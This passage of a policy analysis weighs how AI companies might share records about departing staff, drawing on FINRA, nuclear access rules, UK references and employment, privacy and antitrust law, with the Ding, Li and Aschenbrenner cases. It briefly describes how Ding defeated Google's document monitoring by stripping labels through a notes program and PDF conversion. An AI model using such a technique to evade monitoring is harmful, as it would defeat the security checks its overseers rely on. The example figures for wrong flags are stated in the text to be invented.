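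The FTC had been gentler, and its *LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2013), a letter closing a staff inquiry, recommended no enforcement action. Staff were concerned that employees didn't know other retailers might see their admissions. First Advantage, which had just bought the database, promised to make stores warn people when they signed. A warning would help someone who thought her statement would stay between her and the store, but it would do less for someone who signed because she was afraid of arrest.

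In 2012 HireRight agreed to pay a larger sum, $2.6 million, to settle FTC charges that it had reported expunged convictions, attached records to the wrong people and obstructed disputes. The company also ran a retail theft database, but the charges concerned criminal records. They show that even an agency working from official documents can get a person's history badly wrong.

### What turns a vetting database into a blacklist

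The Scottish Affairs Committee defined blacklisting as systematically denying people work because of information in a database, whether or not the information is accurate. That definition is too broad to be a useful test, because it would also cover a nuclear plant that turned away a worker who had recently failed a drug test. The more important differences between databases are what they record and what the people listed can do about it.

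| Feature | Consulting Association | Esteem |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Companies concealed the whole system | Stores often didn't tell people about the entry, who learned of it when they applied for another job |
| Grounds for listing | No fixed limits; included politics, union work and safety complaints | Theft or fraud, but with no clear rules on what counted as an admission |
| Right to see and answer | None | A legal right to both, though LexisNexis allegedly withheld the key evidence |
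| Outside supervision | None until the 2009 raid | The FTC and the courts, usually after someone complained |

Secrecy did the most damage in Britain because it made every other error harder to correct. Workers couldn't dispute cards they didn't know about, and the regulator couldn't inspect the system until it discovered it. Vague grounds for listing people also let managers count a safety complaint against the worker who made it. Esteem's grounds were much narrower, but the database still included the entry about the socks. A category such as "theft" protects people only if the database also sets a standard of evidence for it.

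Esteem also shows the limits of formal rights. Goode received a notice, wrote back and got an investigation of sorts, but nobody outside the company ruled on whether she had stolen anything. She sued, and the settlement didn't decide the question either. A right to answer protects people much better when the person hearing the answer can examine the evidence and change the result.

Any shared database carries some risks, however open it is. As in finance and nuclear power, the accuser usually writes the entry, and one employer's mistake can shut a person out of jobs at every other employer that uses the database. Records can also be matched to the wrong person. Kerr's cards included guesses about whether two men were twins, and HireRight had matching problems even with far better data.

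Retaliation is harder to prevent than mistaken identity, because people who report problems are often in conflict with the managers who would write their entries. Even if Dave Smith had been able to read and reply to his card, he would still have needed someone outside Carillion to decide whose account to believe.

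## What AI companies share now, and the laws a shared departure record would meet

AI companies already warn one another about attacks on their models, but they have no known counterpart to PADS or Esteem for records about people. They could build one on an existing agreement about technical threats, but they would have to comply with California employment law and federal rules on discrimination and competition.

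### What the Frontier Model Forum covers

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that several large AI developers founded in 2023 to cooperate on safety. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members agreed in March 2025 to exchange: flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around safeguards; threats of unauthorized access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

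The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies that take part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not among them.

Neither document mentions employees, job applicants or departures. The closest category is threats, whose examples include "potential threat actors", a phrase that could cover an engineer who copies model files. But the agreement restricts how companies may use the information they receive. The 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model testing and planning for incidents. Hiring isn't on the list, so a company that learned an engineer's name this way wouldn't have permission to reject his job application because of it.

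The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. In its brief, it warns that companies stop sharing if they fear legal liability or losing ground to competitors, and accusing a named person carries more legal risk than describing a jailbreak. The brief recommends learning from aviation and nuclear power, but it focuses on how those industries share information about risks and incidents, not on their records on pilots and plant workers. Neither the Forum nor anyone else appears to have published a proposal to extend the agreement to named staff.

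The government may also start sharing more information with AI companies. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that the White House has committed to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commitment accompanied an accusation that China was copying American models by training its own on their output, which is a different problem from deciding whom to hire.

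### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software Google uses to train large models.

The Wire China used trial evidence to reconstruct what followed. In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about its employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On December 8 an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was secretly in China, said he had no other job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

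Ding resigned on December 26. Within about three days, an outsider told Google that Ding had been presenting his own company to investors in Beijing, and Google's staff then found the much larger uploads. Google went to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

Suppose Ding had applied to another American AI company instead. A departure record written on the day he resigned would have shown a voluntary resignation and perhaps a closed inquiry into 66 files. A week or so later, Google could have added a serious and well-supported warning. Prosecutors made the case public on March 6, so for about two months a new employer could have learned something from the record that wasn't yet in the news.

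A shared database would not have kept Ding from working for the companies he joined. He was still at Google when a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, and when he later founded his own company, so there was no departure to record. When the startup program MiraclePlus asked him for references, he gave an email address in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him. Prosecutors said Ding had set up the account himself. A shared database would have prevented this deception, because the inquiry would have gone to Google, but American companies would probably not open such a database to a Chinese investor.

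Google could have warned other companies about Ding's method without naming him. He pasted confidential material into a notes program, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for, and then converted the notes to PDF files. This method is an "attack vector", one of the Forum agreement's examples of a threat.

Ding's case also shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google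 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. An entry based on the January verdict would have been wrong by late August, and it may have to change again after the appeals.

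### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI who helped train its model, Grok. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging he had copied trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. The dates below come from xAI's complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The last two columns show what a shared record would have had to contain under nuclear plants' same-day rule and Form U5's 30-day limit, assuming Li's last day was the day he resigned.

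| Date in 2025 | Event, according to xAI | Same-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Li copies confidential files | Nothing | Nothing |
| July 28 | Li resigns | Resignation | Nothing yet |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in its security logs | Accusation | Nothing yet |
| August 19 | Li's start date at OpenAI | Accusation | Nothing yet |
| August 27 | Thirty days have passed since he resigned | Accusation | Accusation |

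A same-day rule would have given OpenAI eight days' notice before Li started, but the brokerage deadline would have fallen eight days after his start date. Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he allegedly copied anything, so a check at that point would have shown a clean record. Even the same-day rule would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had checked again before he started or the system had sent it an alert.

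xAI went to court instead. On September 2 a judge barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its data, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li never became an OpenAI employee, according to OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), so xAI did not need a shared database to keep him from taking its files to a rival.

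The order had safeguards that a database entry might lack. A judge had looked at the evidence, Li's lawyer had spoken at the hearing, and the order would expire in October unless the court extended it. Federal trade secret law also requires judges who restrict someone's employment to have evidence that the person threatens to misuse what they know, not merely that they know it.

Li was also facing a criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports his concern that complying with parts of the order could incriminate him. A right to answer a database entry would have the same problem, because someone who may face charges can't safely write his side of the story, and a later employer might take his silence as an admission.

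### What xAI's suit against OpenAI suggests about motives

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, she wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had not plausibly accused OpenAI of anything. She dismissed an amended version for good in June. Neither ruling decided the separate case against Li.

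One of the eight, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied source code while at xAI. According to OpenAI's account of the complaint, he deleted it before starting his new job at OpenAI. OpenAI argued that xAI had accused others only of joining a competitor after having access to confidential information.

OpenAI was defending itself, but the judge's remark about "a couple" of employees supports the same conclusion. If xAI had contributed to a shared database, it might have listed people merely for joining OpenAI. Brokerages are tempted to do the same when a broker leaves and clients may follow.

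Lin's June ruling also affects how much a hiring company would gain from checking a departure record. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her as calling questions about a candidate's past projects a "routine" part of hiring. A company that asks ordinary questions and never receives stolen material is therefore fairly safe, but it can be liable if it acquires a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, someone took improperly. An entry about Li's copying would have given OpenAI that knowledge. A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to check the database, or to reject everyone in it, including people like Fraiture.

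### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's conduct at OpenAI was harder to classify than Ding's copying, which was clearly not a warning about safety. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Press reports at the time said the company accused him of leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and had sent it to some board members after a security incident. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist. The alleged leak was a different document, about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. He said colleagues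 often did this and he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

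Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he showed an internal document to outsiders, but disagree about whether it contained secrets and why he was dismissed. An entry reading "dismissed for sharing internal information outside the company" could be true but misleading, as the Form U5 about Bodner's deli platter may have been. Aschenbrenner could explain himself on a podcast and later founded an investment fund, but a junior engineer with such an entry might never get an interview.

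Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a similar dispute, a 2026 suit by an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias. If xAI had written a departure record about him, other companies would have read its account of the dismissal before his.

### California's rules on references

Most of these companies have large offices in California, where the law treats answering a question about a former employee differently from volunteering the information. Civil Code section 47(c) gives an employer a qualified privilege for statements about an applicant's job performance or qualifications, provided it bases them on "credible evidence", makes them without malice, and gives them to a prospective employer that asked. The privilege also covers saying whether the employer would rehire the person. California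 courts have held that carelessness alone isn't malice, so an honest but careless employer is usually protected.

Under the same section, the privilege does not cover statements about an applicant's legally protected speech or activities. If Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was legally protected, OpenAI could not rely on this privilege when describing the memo to his next employer.

The Labor Code is stricter:

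- **Section 1050** makes it a crime to use a misrepresentation to prevent a former employee from getting a job, or to try to.
- **Section 1051** makes it a crime to require applicants' fingerprints or photographs in order to pass them to other employers, if the recipients could use them to the applicant's detriment.
- **Section 1052** extends criminal liability to an employer that knowingly allows such conduct or fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it.
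- **Section 1053** allows a truthful statement of why someone left if another party makes a "special request" for it. A statement without such a request counts as initial evidence of a violation, which the employer then has to rebut.
- **Section 1054** lets the worker sue for three times the damages.

Harrow, the data-storage firm that suspected its administrator Pike of theft, could therefore answer truthfully if Tilbury asked about him. If Harrow posted the same words in a database before anyone asked, it would start any lawsuit at a disadvantage. Companies could argue that joining the database counts as a standing request about every applicant, but "special" suggests a question about a particular person. Their argument would be stronger if Tilbury had to ask about Pike by name before Harrow replied.

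Section 1051 would also make it risky for an AI company to collect fingerprints, as the nuclear industry does, so that competitors could later identify the same person. The company would have to match people in some other way, with a greater risk of confusing two engineers who share a name.

### Privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees and job applicants since January 2023. A large company must tell them what it collects and why, and must limit collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. They can ask to see what the company holds about them and to have errors corrected. But the company that made an entry can refuse to correct it if it concludes that the entry is more likely than not accurate.

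The right to deletion would help much less, because it covers only information that a company collected from the person. It wouldn't cover an investigator's conclusion that Li copied files, since that didn't come from Li.

The Act's provision on selling data could cause the most trouble. It defines a sale as giving personal information to a third party for money "or other valuable consideration", and people can opt out of such sales. If each company contributed records in return for access to everyone else's, a court might well count this exchange as a sale. Anyone with a bad record could then opt out, leaving mostly favorable records in the database.

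The Act largely exempts activity that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates. A central database would probably fall under that federal law, which sets duties on consent, accuracy and dispute handling. Companies would then avoid the opt-out but have to follow the rules that LexisNexis allegedly broke with Esteem. They would also have to consider a separate California law on reports about a person's character and reputation. Under that law, an individual can recover at least $10,000 from an operator that charges fees or dues and breaks the rules.

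### Protection for people who raise concerns

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars the developers of these models from retaliating against certain employees who raise safety concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety provisions or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss.

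The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports they make to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. If the law had existed in 2024, Aschenbrenner might have argued that it covered his memo to the board, provided he could connect weak security to a catastrophe on that scale. It would not have covered showing a document to three outside researchers.

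A broader state law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to the government or to a manager who can investigate. It also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for a report made at a previous job, which could matter if a company learned of the report from a shared record.

SB 53 doesn't mention references or databases. But in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the US Supreme Court let a former employee sue over a bad reference that he said was retaliation for a discrimination complaint, and a California court could treat a hostile departure record the same way. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the company's action against them, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. To defend a departure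 record, the company would need a file showing when it began its investigation and what it knew then about the employee's report.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign entity acquire American AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo was about almost exactly this kind of weakness. If the bill became law, a departure record that listed such a report as misconduct would be evidence against the company that wrote the record.

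### National origin

Many of the people in such a database would be immigrants. Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley's AI Race* (2025) reported that seven of the first 11 people hired for Meta's superintelligence laboratory were of Chinese descent. Fear of Chinese espionage is one of the main reasons for wanting better vetting, so companies might watch these employees more closely than others.

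Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and California law prohibit employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. A company can investigate an engineer because he uploaded 600 files, but it can't decide whose uploads to check based on where they were born. A shared database would spread the effects of such bias. If one company searched its Chinese-born staff harder, it would find more violations among them, and every other company would see a pattern partly created by those searches. The Justice Department's "China Initiative" is a warning. Most of its cases against academics of Chinese origin failed, according to The Wire China, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022.

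Neutral criteria can also break the law. A company that recorded "family in a high-risk country" as a security concern would exclude some nationalities far more than others, and might have to prove that the criterion was necessary for the job. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases since a presidential order in April 2025, but workers can still sue. Title VII makes an exception for jobs with national security requirements, but only if a statute or executive order imposes those requirements. AI companies could not create that exception by agreeing on requirements among themselves.

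### Antitrust

Silicon Valley companies have already paid to settle a lawsuit over secret hiring agreements. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. Emails that emerged in a later lawsuit showed that when a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, and Google dismissed the recruiter. In that lawsuit, around 64,000 workers argued that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and another defendant, Lucasfilm, settled for $20 million in 2013, and the other four companies settled for $415 million in 2015.

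A departure database would have a better purpose, but the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, would still apply because the members compete for the same engineers. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s show roughly what the Act allows. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers exchanged information about customers' debts and contracts that buyers could abuse. The Court allowed this, partly because the companies hadn't agreed on what to do with the information. In *Anderson v. Shipowners Association* (1926), shipowners required sailors to register with a central office and hired only through it. The Court let a sailor's suit go ahead because the owners had given up their freedom to choose their own crews.

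AI companies would therefore face much less legal risk if each decided for itself whether to hire someone with a bad record. A rule that no member may hire a listed person would look like a group boycott, which courts often condemn without asking whether it did any good. Nuclear plants follow something close to such a rule, but only because a federal regulation requires it.

An entry about stolen files has an obvious security purpose, but if it also gave the person's salary or next employer, members could use it to hold down pay or discourage staff from leaving. Excluding competitors could also be a problem. If the database became important for hiring and xAI couldn't join, xAI might argue that its rivals were using it to obstruct a competitor, much as NextEra objected to losing access to PADS.

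AI companies are already in court over how far they may cooperate. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that now includes xAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

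Those plaintiffs have to persuade a court that public statements amount to an agreement. Companies that shared a departure database would have signed an agreement, so nobody would need to infer one. Before signing, they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would not stop an engineer from suing, but to get one the companies would have to describe the database to the government before it held anyone's name.

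## Three ways AI companies could share departure records, worked through with numbers

AI companies that want to warn one another about security misconduct could adapt one of three systems already used in other industries. They could publish people's reasons for leaving, as FINRA partly does for brokers. They could share only whether each company had trusted a person with sensitive systems, as nuclear plants do. Or they could skip the database and promise to answer one another's reference requests truthfully, as Britain requires of financial firms.

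The table gives a version of each for AI companies. "Sensitive access" means permission to copy or change a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training code or the systems that protect them.

| | Public register | Closed access status | Duty to give references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Former employer | The company's security official | Former employer |
| Who reads | Anyone | Security officials at member companies, with the applicant's signed consent | The company that asked |
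| What triggers an entry | The departure of anyone with sensitive access | Any grant, refusal or end of access | A request from a company considering the person |
| What the person can see and contest | The entry, after filing; can post a reply or go to arbitration | Their record and the file behind it; can demand an independent review | The allegation, but not necessarily the reference |
| When it expires | Ten years after the person leaves the industry | Five years after access ends | Six years, except for serious misconduct |
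| Who supervises | A regulator that can fine companies | A regulator or outside auditor who can inspect the database | A regulator, or an arbitrator named in the companies' contract |
| What immunity it needs | A statute protecting honest statements against every kind of claim | A signed release limited to authorized use | Little beyond the existing qualified privilege |

### A public register

The main reason to publish brokers' records is that clients can look up the person who handles their money. People who use an AI model don't choose the researchers who trained it, so a public register would protect them little better than a private system. A public register would also do the most harm to anyone wrongly accused, because reporters and landlords could read the accusation as easily as employers could.

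Publishing the register would itself create a security risk. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find people who know how an American company protects its models and have a reason to resent that company.

Openness lets outsiders check how companies use the system, as economists did with BrokerCheck. A reporter might notice that one company had dismissed five safety researchers in a year for "mishandling documents". But companies could allow much of the same scrutiny by publishing totals without names.

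A register would also need the most new law. AI companies have no counterpart to FINRA, and California's privilege for references covers only replies to a prospective employer's request. A legislature would have to create the regulator, the duty to file and the immunity for companies that file.

### A closed access status

In this design, everyone with sensitive access has an entry, so being listed does not count against anyone. Each entry lists the company, the dates and a status, such as "ended favorably" or "ended unfavorably". A company that sees an unfavorable status can ask for the reasons with the applicant's consent.

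The statuses would mean little without a common standard like the one nuclear plants follow. If one AI company recorded "unfavorably" only for theft and another used it for a lost laptop, readers could not tell from the status alone which had happened.

AI companies could copy some of the safeguards that the Code of Federal Regulations sets for nuclear plants. The plants must make their shared records available to the NRC, and any electronic archive must prevent people from altering stored entries. But AI companies should send disputes to someone outside the company rather than to their own managers, as nuclear plants do. For antitrust reasons, each AI company should also make its own hiring decisions.

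### Britain's duty to give references

British financial firms tell one another about former staff directly, in documents called regulatory references. *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, a chapter of the handbook of the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), contains the rules, which cover directors, senior managers and other staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers.

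Before filling one of these jobs, a firm must take reasonable steps to get a reference from the candidate's current employer and every other employer of the past six years. A financial firm that receives such a request has to answer, normally within four weeks. It uses a standard form with seven questions:

- **Questions A to D** cover the jobs the person held.
- **Question E** asks whether the firm ever concluded that the person was not "fit and proper" for a regulated role.
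- **Question F** asks about formal warnings, suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts for breaking conduct rules or being unfit for a role.
- **Question G** asks for anything else that the firm reasonably considers relevant to the person's fitness.

The firm must answer every question, even if only by ticking "No", so it can't just confirm a job title and dates, as Harrow did when Tilbury asked about Pike.

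Most answers cover the past six years. That limit doesn't apply to serious misconduct, but the FCA advises that conduct generally becomes less serious for this purpose as it ages, and that a small act of dishonesty many years ago may not need reporting.

For six years after the person leaves, the firm must send an update if it learns anything that would have changed the reference in an important way. To do this, it has to find out whether the person still works for the firm that received the reference, and that firm must answer even if it isn't told why.

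Such an update could have helped in the case of Xuechen Li, who accepted OpenAI's offer before he allegedly copied xAI's files. xAI found the evidence eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI, and under the British rule it would have had to correct any clean reference soon afterwards.

Firms also may not sign any agreement, including a settlement of an employment claim, that limits what they disclose. A firm that signs one anyway must still disclose the information, so it cannot trade a good reference for a quiet resignation.

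The British rules differ most from Form U5 when someone leaves during an investigation. A brokerage must report an open review of suspected fraud or theft on Form U5, but a British firm doesn't have to disclose anything it hasn't properly verified. In April 2026 the FCA added guidance on these cases, after hearing that the British form might miss damaging information. Firms should now consider reporting suspected misconduct if it would matter to the new employer and they have good enough grounds to believe it. They still should not rely on "unproven allegations or mere suspicions". Some respondents to the FCA's consultation remained worried about fairness.

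Moreno, the broker whose client accused him of forgery, would have done better under these rules. Baxter would probably have left the accusation out of its reference while its review was open, and would have had to tell his new firm, Colby, only if the review found forgery. The drawback is that Colby would have employed him for nearly three months without warning, even if he was guilty.

A British firm must take reasonable care over the facts and opinions in a reference, and it should normally let the person respond to an allegation before reporting it. If it never asked for his side, it can't just leave the allegation out, and has to go back and ask him. But it doesn't have to show him the reference or include his answer, and nobody independent checks the reference before it is sent. If the reference is wrong, he may have to sue. A careless British firm may be easier to sue than a careless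 Californian one, because carelessness alone doesn't defeat California's privilege.

British regulators proposed on October 22, 2026, to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were suitable. But for many of them, a reference is required because the firm is about to issue a certificate, so regulators would have to tie that requirement to something else to keep it. The complaints summarized in the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) were mostly about the yearly certificates, which several respondents called a formality. A few respondents asked for a clearer process for references.

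AI companies could take on similar duties by contract, without new legislation. When asked about a named person, each company would describe only its own experience with them. This would avoid most of the problems that a database would have under credit-reporting law and California's Labor Code. The contract would have to name someone who could penalize a company for hiding a theft or inventing one.

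### How many flags would be wrong

Any of these systems would sometimes warn companies about innocent people. The figures in this example are invented, because no public data show how often AI companies' staff commit security misconduct or how often their employers wrongly suspect them. A "flag" is any warning that reaches the next company, whether through a register, a status or a reference.

Suppose 2,000 people move between AI companies in a year, and 20 of them have committed security misconduct, such as copying model files. Their former employers flag half of the 20 and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 1,980.

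- Correct flags: 20 × 0.5 = 10
- Wrong flags: 1,980 × 0.01 = 19.8, or about 20

Two of every three flags would be wrong, even though employers would flag only 1 percent of innocent people. Innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so that error rate would produce more false flags than correct ones.

Now suppose an independent reviewer examines every flag before another company sees it. The reviewer removes 80 percent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 10 percent of the correct ones. About 9 correct flags and 4 wrong ones remain, so roughly 69 percent are now correct.

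The review spares about 16 innocent people and loses one correct warning. Without that warning, the new employer still controls what each person can copy, which reduces the risk that a single thief takes a model worth billions.

The result depends heavily on how often employers flag innocent people. The next table changes only that rate. (Percentages come from the unrounded figures.)

| Innocent people flagged | Wrong flags before review | Share of flags that are right | Wrong flags after review | Share of flags that are right |
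|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 83% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 50% | 2 | 82% |
| 1% | 20 | 34% | 4 | 69% |
| 3% | 59 | 14% | 12 | 43% |

At a rate of 3 percent, most flags are wrong even after the review, while at 0.1 percent most are right even without it. Companies can influence this rate by choosing what to flag. A rule like Form U5's, which covers open investigations, would probably produce more wrong flags than the British rule, which calls for verification. But the British rule would also miss some guilty people whose employers hadn't yet gathered enough evidence.

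The number of guilty people also matters, and companies can't choose it. If only 4 of the 2,000 had committed misconduct and all other rates were as in the original example, about 2 correct flags and 4 wrong ones would remain after the review. A scheme that performed well in a year with many thefts could flag mostly innocent people in a year with few.

Wrong flags also accumulate. If each lasts six years, about 24 innocent people in the original example would have a current flag after six years, or about 120 if nobody reviewed the flags. Of each year's 20 guilty people, 11 would change jobs without a flag, 10 because their employers never flagged them and one because the reviewer made a mistake.

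### A researcher who wrote to a regulator

These calculations treat every flag as right or wrong, but some accusations are true and still shouldn't count against the person. Suppose a researcher named Hallam believes that her employer, an AI company called Norwood, has misled a state regulator about how well it protects its models. She sends the regulator 40 internal documents. Norwood finds the transfer in its logs and dismisses her for breaching its confidentiality policy.

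Norwood says six of the documents describe training methods and have nothing to do with Hallam's complaint. She says she sent the whole folder because she had no time to sort it. She then applies to a rival company, Farley.

With a public register, Norwood truthfully writes that it discharged Hallam for sending confidential documents outside the company, and anyone can read the entry. Hallam can reply that she sent them to a regulator, but then every future employer will know that she reported her last one. She could also go to arbitration, but Brent Bodner's award came almost two years after JPMorgan dismissed him, and Farley is unlikely to hold a job open that long.

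With a closed database, Farley sees only that Norwood ended her access unfavorably. Unless Farley asks for the file, it can't distinguish her from someone who sold the same 40 documents to a competitor. If it has other good candidates, it may not bother to ask.

Hallam can demand a review, but if the reviewer decides only whether she sent the documents, the entry will be upheld, because she did. The reviewer should also consider who received them and whether her conduct suggests a danger to another company. Sending six irrelevant files to a regulator may have broken Norwood's policy, but it is poor evidence that she would give Farley's models to a rival or a foreign government. On that test, Norwood should have to change the status.

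She would also need a quick decision, since an "under review" status could be enough to lose her the job. But a very short deadline could lead to careless rulings. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that deadlines for reporting AI incidents can produce premature and unreliable reports if they assume the analysis is already complete.

Under a duty to give references, Norwood writes nothing until Farley asks, and must then report the dismissal and explain the basis for it. The FCA expects a reference to be fair and as complete as possible, so Norwood would find it hard to justify leaving out who received the documents. Farley would probably learn of the transfer and that the documents went to a regulator at the same time, which is better for Hallam than a record showing only her status. But Norwood would choose the words, Hallam might never see them, and the British chapter makes no exception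 for whistleblowers.

Two of the British rules could hurt her. Workers who settle a dispute with an employer often want a neutral reference as part of the deal, but the ban on agreements to stay silent would stop Norwood from promising one. The other rule would let Norwood revise its account only if new facts changed its view of what she had done.

The duty to update also has a gap. If a court later ruled that the law protected Hallam's report, Norwood would have to correct its reference only if Farley had hired her or still intended to. If Farley had turned her down because of the reference, it might never find out that the reference was wrong. AI companies could fix this by requiring employers to send corrections to everyone who received the original reference.

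Companies would need a rule, whichever design they chose, that a report to a public authority is never a reason for an entry. Someone outside the company would have to apply that rule before any other employer saw the accusation. Norwood could still file an entry on Hallam if she had sent the same folder to a competitor.

### Too few employers

Six companies are in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, so someone dismissed by one has only five others to apply to. Suppose each of the five would reject a flagged applicant four times out of five, and each decided independently (these odds are also invented). About a third of flagged applicants would then get no offer from any of them. The real share would probably be higher, because all five would be reacting to the same warning. Brokers with bad records have more choices, including firms that already employ many people like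 them.

Companies could reduce this harm by using flags to limit what people can access instead of whether they can be hired. Farley could then hire a flagged researcher to study models that anyone can download, and keep her away from its own weights. That wouldn't help an engineer who has only ever trained the largest models. In such cases the review has to come before the flag, because a correction a year later may come after every suitable employer has rejected the engineer.

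The scheme should also cover only specific, serious acts, such as copying weights, sabotaging a system or selling secrets. A category like "security concerns" would flag more innocent people, and the table shows how quickly that makes the warnings unreliable.

### Companies outside the scheme

No agreement among American companies would have kept Linwei Ding from working with Chinese startups. A flagged person could also join an American company outside the scheme or start one. Many brokers who left FINRA's register moved into insurance. A scheme limited to the largest AI companies could likewise push risky people toward smaller ones with weaker security.

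Under the British rules, a firm must request references even from employers outside finance or abroad, although the FCA accepts that some won't provide enough information and that foreign law may prevent others from responding. British firms must also provide references for staff who worked in their overseas offices. Since April 2026, they have had to provide them to companies still applying for authorization, so a new firm can check its first employees before it opens.

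AI companies could extend the same right to any startup that accepted the rules on consent and fairness. The Frontier Model Forum is already working to bring more AI developers into its exchange of technical information. A small company could join a references agreement more easily than a database, because it would only have to ask and answer questions.

This still leaves people who go to employers that want stolen secrets. Those employers have no reason to ask for a reference, so only criminal law, court orders and the original company's security can stop the theft or limit the damage. A sharing scheme protects only the companies that use it when they hire.

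### Insiders with clean records

A foreign government that wanted a spy inside an AI company would look for someone no employer had accused. That person would pass every check described here. A "favorable" status could make matters worse if the new company relied on it and watched the new hire less closely.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to keep a list of the people who still need to enter their most vital areas, and a manager must reapprove it at least every 31 days. An AI company could do the same for everyone who can copy its weights, and remove people who have moved to other work.

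Such controls work against both spies and ordinary thieves, and they don't require anyone to judge a person's character. They would also limit the damage from the 11 guilty people in the example who change jobs without being flagged. A company without these controls would gain more from adding them than from joining a departure scheme.

### Using entries against staff

An employer could threaten to report someone who planned to join a competitor, or could reinterpret an old mistake after an employee complained about safety. If Norwood's staff believed that the company could end their careers with one entry, some might stay in jobs they wanted to leave or keep quiet about problems, even if it never wrote one.

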